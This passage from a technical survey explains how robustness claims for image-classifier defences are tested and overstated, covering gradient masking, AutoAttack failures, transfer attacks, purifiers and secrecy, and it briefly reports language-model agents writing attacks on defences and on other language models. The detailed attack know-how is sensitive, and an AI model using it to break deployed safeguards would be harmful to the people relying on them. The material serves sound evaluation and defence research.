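Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues built a random ensemble from three different network designs without front ends, and trained each network against small perturbations. AutoAttack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%, about the average of its members under PGD. Averaging over the random choices, as EOT does, was enough to overcome the randomness. AutoAttack failed only when masking and randomness were combined, because the masking stopped its gradient attacks and the randomness stopped Square Attack.

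The gap was largest when the frozen classifiers had themselves been adversarially trained, at 2/255. The ensemble then kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% when Boytsov and colleagues computed perturbations on the classifiers without their front ends and transferred them to the complete system. For the guided denoiser of 2017, the attack that worked was instead the gradient attack on the whole system. The new front end returns an image close to the one it receives, so perturbations computed without it still mostly work on the complete system, and leaving it out removes the misleading gradient. The better attack depends on the defence, so an evaluator who always runs the same one will eventually use the weaker attack and overstate a defence's robustness.

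RobustBench would reject the random ensemble, but anyone can run AutoAttack on a random defence. Boytsov and colleagues did so without realising that the attack could fail. The program prints a warning and recommends its version for random defences, but they call the warning easy to miss. The recommended version drops Square Attack and keeps only APGD with EOT, so it has no protection against masked gradients.

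### Testing the attack instead of the model

An evaluator who suspects the suite can examine how the attack behaved. The 2019 checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues is still the usual starting point. Besides the comparisons between attack results described earlier, it asks for

- a precise threat model, and released code and weights
- the accuracy on unaltered images alongside the accuracy under attack
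- an adaptive attack, and a check that it beats the non-adaptive ones
- at least one attack without gradients and one that sees only labels
- a transfer attack from a similar model
- a curve of accuracy against budget, instead of a single figure.

Plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget would have shown that the attacks on the front end were failing. Accuracy fell much more slowly than for ordinary adversarially trained networks and stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. Other checks are less dependable. For example, k-Winners-Take-All had passed the comparison between white-box and transfer attacks even though its robustness was overstated.

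*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turns some of this advice into measurements that a program can take while the attack runs. One detects zero or unusable gradients. Another detects an attack that was still making progress when it stopped, and a third detects one that found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't adversarial. Each measurement points to a specific way to fix the attack, which an accuracy figure alone cannot do.

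Zimmermann and colleagues' test with planted adversarial examples goes further because it estimates how often the attack finds examples that are known to exist. It would probably have missed the problem with dummy classes, though, because it replaces the network's last layer, which contains them. AutoAttack could find every planted example in the modified network and still move real images into the dummy classes of the original.

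Software is another source of error. AttackBench, which Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compares 102 attacks and implementations on nine networks, with the same computing allowance for each. It scores an attack by the area under its curve of accuracy against budget, where a smaller area means a stronger attack:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

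*A*₀ is the area if the attack never succeeds, and *A*_best is the area using the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. If *A*₀ is 9, *A*_best is 3 and an attack's area is 4, the attack scores 5/6, or 83%.

On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, the widely used ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the loss function or the number of restarts. "Accuracy under APGD" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers, even for the same network and budget. Many libraries also return the image from the attack's last step even when an earlier step produced a better one, which is one of the faults that Pintor and colleagues' indicators detect.

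### Ensembles that measure their own shortfall

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack does not indicate how much it has missed. An evaluator also cannot use more computing time to get a tighter estimate.

They use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. One run per image then gives the accuracy at every budget, since an image whose smallest known perturbation is 5/255 counts as robust at 4/255 and broken at 6/255. To decide which attacks to combine, they

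1. ran a large pool of attacks on 17 models and recorded each attack's progress every ten queries,
2. started from an empty ensemble,
3. gave more queries to whichever attack would raise the average optimality most per query added, and
4. repeated this until the allowance of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries ran out.

A query here is one forward or backward pass through the network. The largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models not used in the selection under the ℓ∞ distance, 12 under ℓ2 and all 13 under ℓ1.

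The margins matter more than the counts. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack scored at least 98.2% optimality on all 13, so there was little left to gain. Under ℓ2, its lowest score was 93.67%, on an ImageNet model where the new ensemble reached 98.42%. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by interpolating linearly between about ten budgets, which may have lowered its scores by a few tenths of a point. The study therefore suggests that AutoAttack works well against adversarially trained networks under the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

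A score close to 100% does not guarantee that the ensemble will work as well against other defences. "Optimal" means as good as the whole pool, and the pool consists of gradient attacks that share one criterion for success. If they all followed a masked gradient or ended up in a dummy class, the ensemble could still score close to 100%. The curves are also useful because they show whether a defence's lead at the standard budget holds at a larger one, which it may not. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

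### From searching over components to language-model agents

Adapting an attack often means swapping a familiar part, such as the loss or the gradient of one layer. In 2021 Chengyuan Yao, Pavol Bielik and colleagues wrote a program that automates this. It builds attacks from a stock of algorithms, settings, loss functions and changes to the network, tries them on a given defence and keeps the strongest. For ten of the defences they tested, it found attacks stronger than AutoAttack. But the program can only combine what is already in its stock, so it would not have produced a loss for dummy classes unless somebody had first supplied the components.

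Language models can read a defence's code and write an attack adapted to it. GPT-4 did this for AI-Guardian in 2023 under Carlini's direction. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do it without human direction. They searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to arXiv over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercise-style implementations from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

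The agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals. The first two rows of the table come from the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from early 2025, and the other two come from the version at the ICML conference that summer.

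| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first version also shows where the agents got stuck. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. Most of the losses came before the attack itself, in getting old research code to work. None of the models in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, the first release of a software library that has since changed a great deal, because they kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 does not contain. The agents also never found the remedy when a defence's gradients pointed the wrong way. Giving them a published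 paper that had already broken the defence did not help much.

These percentages are weak evidence of how many of the defences are robust. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success is not a definitive break, since they may have run a defence with poor settings. An agent's failure, like any failed attack, doesn't settle whether the defence is robust. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its accuracy after twenty steps of PGD, so it would correctly count as unbroken under that attack.

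They also don't describe what agents can do now, because Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and much stronger models have followed. In the neighbouring field of attacks on language models, agents have since gone beyond reproducing known attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could read, modify and test a library of attack code devised new white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without the library.

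## Transfer attacks on defences that hold up

Adversarially trained networks have kept much of their claimed robustness through repeated re-evaluation, and AutoAttack comes close to the best known attacks on them under the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Their white-box robustness figures are therefore probably close to the true values, which makes these networks useful for measuring how much a transfer test overstates robustness.

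For *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks that do not use the target's weights on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255. Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of images whose label the attack changes:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

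Attack success rate and robust accuracy don't add up to 100%, because robust accuracy also counts as errors the images that the network got wrong before any attack. For the adversarially trained network, AutoAttack's success rate is 43.84%, while RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 34.96%.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
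| AutoAttack | The target's weights | – | 43.84% |
| Square Attack | Up to 1,000 queries | Over 40% | 16.05% |
| SignFlip | Up to 1,000 queries, labels only | 40% or less | 4.29% |
| TREMBA | Four surrogates and queries | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| BASES | Ten surrogates and queries | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| LGV | One surrogate | 90.11% | 2.92% |
| MIM | One surrogate | 57.77% | 1.68% |

All the surrogates were undefended. LGV and MIM used a WideResNet50-2, a wider relative of the target. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves its weights at 40 points as it trains, and attacks the saved versions together.

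LGV was the most successful pure transfer attack on the adversarially trained network, but AutoAttack found fifteen times as many adversarial examples on the same network. An evaluator who saw only LGV's two results would conclude that adversarial training removes almost every adversarial example. Adversarial training does protect the network, since more than half of the labels withstood AutoAttack, but the transfer test overstates that protection by about 41 percentage points.

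More computation did little to close this gap. Quadrupling it for the two hybrid attacks left BASES's success rate below 3% and raised TREMBA's only to 5.24%. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, LGV succeeded on 15.16% of images, and five times as many steps raised that to 16.39%. The figure for Square Attack may be less conclusive, because the attack was limited to 1,000 queries, a tenth of what its designers allowed.

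### Does white-box robustness predict the rest?

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine defended networks from RobustBench. Networks that withstood AutoAttack better generally also withstood the other attacks better. AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.53% on a small ResNet-18 to 25.98% on a large Swin-L transformer, while Square Attack's fell from 20.58% to 8.65% and LGV's from 2.27% to 1.03%. A company that chooses a network for its white-box robustness will therefore usually get one that also resists attackers without access to its weights. Among the best four networks, however, further gains against AutoAttack bring no further gains against the other attacks.

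Inferring robustness from accuracy under transfer attacks is riskier. Three of the nine networks had the same kind of adversarial training and differed in size. Of these, AutoAttack succeeded most often on the smallest, the ResNet-18, but each of the ten pure transfer attacks succeeded least often on it. Ranking the three by transfer accuracy would have put the weakest first.

One of the nine, an ensemble of an adversarially trained Swin-L and an ordinary ConvNeXtV2, is an exception. AutoAttack succeeds on it least often, on 25.48% of images, but MIM succeeds on 2.03%, compared with 0.56% for an adversarially trained Swin-L alone and 1.28% for the ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ConvNeXtV2 is responsible, because it probably shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates. The differences are small in absolute terms, and at 8/255 MIM succeeds less often on the ensemble (3.46%)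 than on the ResNet-18 (4.08%). Even so, a good AutoAttack score did not guarantee the best resistance to transfer.

### Surrogates with the same defence

The figures so far come from undefended surrogates, the only kind used in much of the literature. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how this choice affects the results, using nine attacks and 181 models. The targets included 66 defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, which misclassified 12.28% of unaltered images on average. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to that error at 8/255. The defended surrogate is a network of middling robustness from the same collection.

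| Attack, computed on the surrogate | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 |
| AutoAttack | 1.59 | 12.77 |

The best attack added 4.61 points with undefended surrogates and 17.19 with the defended one, or 3.73 times as much. The ranking also changed, so an evaluator who had compared attacks using undefended surrogates would have picked OPS, which is well behind VNI-FGSM when the surrogate is defended. AutoAttack did worst of the six with undefended surrogates, which fits the earlier point that a better attack on a model other than the target may not be better on the target. On defended ImageNet networks at 4/255 the change was smaller, from 3.67 points for the best attack to about 8.

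Even 17.19 points is less than a white-box attacker achieves. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench's list loses about 20 points to AutoAttack.

The surrogate apparently needs the right kind of defence, but not a particularly good one. Fenaux and colleagues took one network from each tenth of the CIFAR-10 ranking and used each to attack all the other defended networks. For every attack, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its usefulness was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but with ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance or a moderate real effect.

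Djilani and colleagues found the same advantage with a different set of attacks. They replaced an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with an adversarially trained one. Against Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Success on the robust targets rose by 6.42 percentage points on average, although AutoAttack still succeeded far more often. They also found, on 1,000 images, that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the models' designs differ. Better alignment corresponds to a larger cos φ in the earlier formula for transferred damage.

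LGV gained much less from the change because its extra training at a high learning rate erased the surrogate's robustness. An evaluator who starts from a defended surrogate can therefore end up attacking with an undefended one. Djilani and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy on all ten of the LGV networks they checked, whereas the GHOST variants of the same surrogate averaged 51.54%.

The study by Awad and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the error. They trained their networks to resist changes of 2/255, and the defended targets kept 48.09% accuracy against attacks of 16/255 made on ordinary surrogates. With access to the weights, PGD left none of their 36 defended networks above 12.8% accuracy at a budget of only 5/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the 48.09% was at least about 35 points too high, allowing for some difference between the two sets of test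 images.

These studies disagree about undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates were more effective against these too, reducing accuracy to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for undefended surrogates. Djilani and colleagues found them much less effective, with GHOST's success rate falling from 49.36% to 17.95%, and Fenaux and colleagues agree. The likely cause is the perturbation budget, which was 16/255 in the first study and 4/255 or 8/255 in the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers on 68% to 96% of images at 16/255, while a robust ResNet-50 surrogate at 4/255 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6%. The paper warns that changes as large as 16/255 may damage the image content, in which case many models fail even without a shared weakness.

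Awad and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks fail together because they learn the same object-level features. A perturbation that disrupts those features in one network would therefore disrupt them in others. They examined which pixels most influenced each network's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, an ordinary DenseNet121 relied on feather texture and patches of background, while an adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example images.

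### Purifiers that fail together

Purifiers share weaknesses to a much greater degree. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* puts each of eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50 and attacks each system at 4/255 in two ways. The first attack runs PGD on the classifier alone. The second runs PGD with averaging through the classifier and a ninth purifier placed in front of it, a diffusion model that takes only three denoising steps. Neither attack computes anything on the purifier under test.

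| Purifier under test | Errors on unaltered images | Attack computed on the bare classifier | Attack computed through another purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| Average of all eight | 7.3% | 16.5% | 79.5% |

(The paper reports an average of 80.4% for the stronger attack because it includes the classifier without a purifier.) Against DiffPure, the attack built on the classifier alone caused hardly more errors than DiffPure makes without an attack, so a test using it would have revealed almost no weakness. The attack that included an unrelated purifier in the surrogate fooled the system on most images.

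Both attackers had the weights of the target's classifier, since every system used the same one. The paper says this isolates the purifier's contribution, and that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer. When the surrogate used a simple blurring filter instead of the diffusion model, success against DiffPure was only 7.4%. But a company may keep both its classifier and its purifier private, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 79.5% would remain in that case.

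The same paper measured far less transfer among four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers of different designs. PGD images crafted on one classifier fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, although PGD's success rate with full access ranged from 14.2% to 42.0%. OPS, an attack designed to transfer, fooled them 5.9% of the time. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", therefore describes the purifiers better than the classifiers. The paper adds that stronger attacks may yet expose the classifiers in the same way, but this is still a conjecture.

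### Claims limited to transfer

A defender may not need to promise robustness to every allowed perturbation. Fenaux and colleagues argue that transfer attackers are more realistic than white-box or query-based attackers, because companies guard their weights closely and can limit queries, whereas a transfer attacker needs to submit only one finished image. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) go further and call the white-box threat model unrealistic. They add that a strong attack takes expertise in both machine learning and the application, as a decade of failed evaluations has shown.

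A defender who accepts this can make a smaller claim, about a stated collection 𝒮 of surrogates and attacks:

$$\text{accuracy against } \mathcal{S} \;=\; \min_{A\in\mathcal{S}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The minimum is outside the average because an attacker who sees no outputs from the target has to choose one attack in advance. In the earlier example, two attacks each broke 40 of 100 images, so this accuracy would be 60%. That fairly describes the risk from such an attacker, even though true robust accuracy is at most 25%.

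*Ensemble Adversarial Training* is a defence built for a claim of this kind. Ordinary single-step adversarial training has a loophole. The network being trained also supplies the gradients for its own training examples, so it can lower its loss by making those gradients misleading instead of becoming robust. The remedy is to take some of the examples from other networks, trained beforehand and then frozen:

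1. Choose a few finished networks as outside sources.
2. For each batch of training images, pick either the current network or one of the outside sources.
3. Compute single-step perturbations on the network picked, and use them to replace half of the batch.
4. Update the current network on the mixed batch and go back to the second step.

Training the current network cannot weaken adversarial examples made on other networks. The test used 20 transfer attacks with a perturbation size of 16/256, all made on networks that were not used in training, and the table gives the highest error that any of them caused.

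| Training | Inception v3, unaltered | Inception v3, worst transfer attack | Inception ResNet v2, unaltered | Inception ResNet v2, worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 27.0% |

For the larger network, the worst attack added fewer than seven points to the ordinary error. The paper acknowledges that this protection does not extend to white-box attackers. When an attacker with the weights took a small random step and then a single gradient step, the single-step-trained Inception v3 had an error of 64.8%, and the paper describes the results for ensemble training as similar. The same kind of network therefore had an error of 34% under the worst transfer attack and roughly 65% under a white-box attack that needs little computation. The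 34% figure is misleading only if it is quoted without its threat model.

Sitawarin and colleagues designed their defence, PubDef, against attackers who use publicly available models as surrogates. They modelled the choice of attack and defence as a two-player game and tested PubDef with 24 public models and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, PubDef kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network, and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images.

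This is a large gain under the stated threat model, which does not cover an attacker with the weights. The 62% is only an upper bound on PubDef's accuracy under white-box attack. Mistaking it for white-box accuracy would put PubDef above the best ImageNet network on RobustBench's list, which keeps 59.68%. The 36% is also surprisingly low. It is close to the accuracy under AutoAttack of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*, where transfer attacks changed fewer than 3% of the labels. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so their figures do not contradict each other, but the contrast shows that "accuracy under transfer attack" means little without a list of the surrogates.

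### What secrecy is worth

If attackers do best with a surrogate that matches the target, a defender might gain by hiding whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the gain with game theory. The defender deploys either a defended or an undefended network, and the attacker picks a surrogate of one kind or the other without knowing the defender's choice. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the targets' average error is

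| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose the defender always deploys the defended network. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error is 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by deploying the undefended network now and then, with a probability *q* that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

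$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) \;=\; 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

This gives *q* = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5%, and an error of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. Hiding the choice therefore lowers the error by 0.34 percentage points.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy gave no benefit on CIFAR-10 and a benefit of 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues read this as support for a conflict between transparency and security. The effect is in the direction they describe, but gains this small could change with a different selection of networks. To get these gains, the defender would also have to run a network with no white-box robustness about a fifth of the time.

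The calculation also doesn't favour hiding the method. In a game like this, where one side's loss is the other's gain, the defender could publish the 21.5% and both networks' training methods without losing anything, as long as the attacker cannot tell which network is answering. Only the draw has to stay secret, which Kerckhoffs' principle, as applied to defences earlier, allows.

Secrecy looks far more valuable against an attacker who never considers a defended surrogate. Restricting the attacker to undefended surrogates lowered the targets' error by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. This is the same unaware attacker considered in 2017, and the defender loses the advantage once the attacker downloads a defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, which is publicly available.

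### How much an outsider has to know

Transfer tests can also understate robustness by giving the attacker information that a real one may not have. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out that the surrogate and target have usually learned from the same images and list of classes. They collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google, trained surrogates on a small part of them, and used the surrogates to train a network that generates perturbations. The targets were ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

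| Surrogates | Training data and classes | Drop in the targets' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 71.93 points |
| The same four designs | Collected pictures, 14 classes | 61.02 points |
| Three networks | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 57.80 points |
| The same three designs | Collected pictures, 14 classes | 40.33 points |
| The same three designs | Collected pictures, 2 classes | 33.63 points |

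Sharing the target's data and classes helped the attacker, so a defence may protect somewhat better against real outsiders than a standard transfer test suggests. But attackers who had to gather their own pictures still did great damage, even with 14 classes instead of 1,000. Jalwana and colleagues changed the data and the number of classes together, so the effect of each is unclear. They also did not test defended targets, so their results don't show how much weaker an attack on such a target would be if the attacker trained a defended surrogate on collected pictures instead of the target's data.

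Keeping a defence's weights secret protects it less than it seems to, because attackers can use similar published defences in its place. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* makes this argument about purifiers, whose methods are often public even when a company's own version is not. The ensemble-trained network was itself made public. It came first of 70 entries in the first development round of the NIPS 2017 competition, with a score of 95.3%, and its designers then released it. Attackers could then compute perturbations on the same weights that many of the final entries contained. One of those entries, which altered images at random before passing them to the released network, kept 53.6% accuracy against every attack in the final. The defence still gave some protection after the release, but 53.6% is far below 95.3%, even allowing for a different round and stricter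 scoring.

Query limits are a more dependable barrier if they are tight. Square Attack achieved a 16.05% success rate in *RobustBlack* with at most 1,000 queries per image, so a company that relies on a limit should report accuracy at the number of queries it allows.

The hardest problem for a claim limited to transfer is that the collection 𝒮 keeps growing after publication. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* proves a bound on the error from future transfer attacks, provided they are not, on average, "much stronger" than the attacks used in training. Nobody can check that condition for an attack that does not exist yet. Defenders also add to the collection, because every robust network they publish is a possible surrogate for attacking the others. Djilani and colleagues reviewed the top 20 defences on RobustBench's ImageNet list and found none whose designers had examined whether it would help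 attackers as a surrogate.
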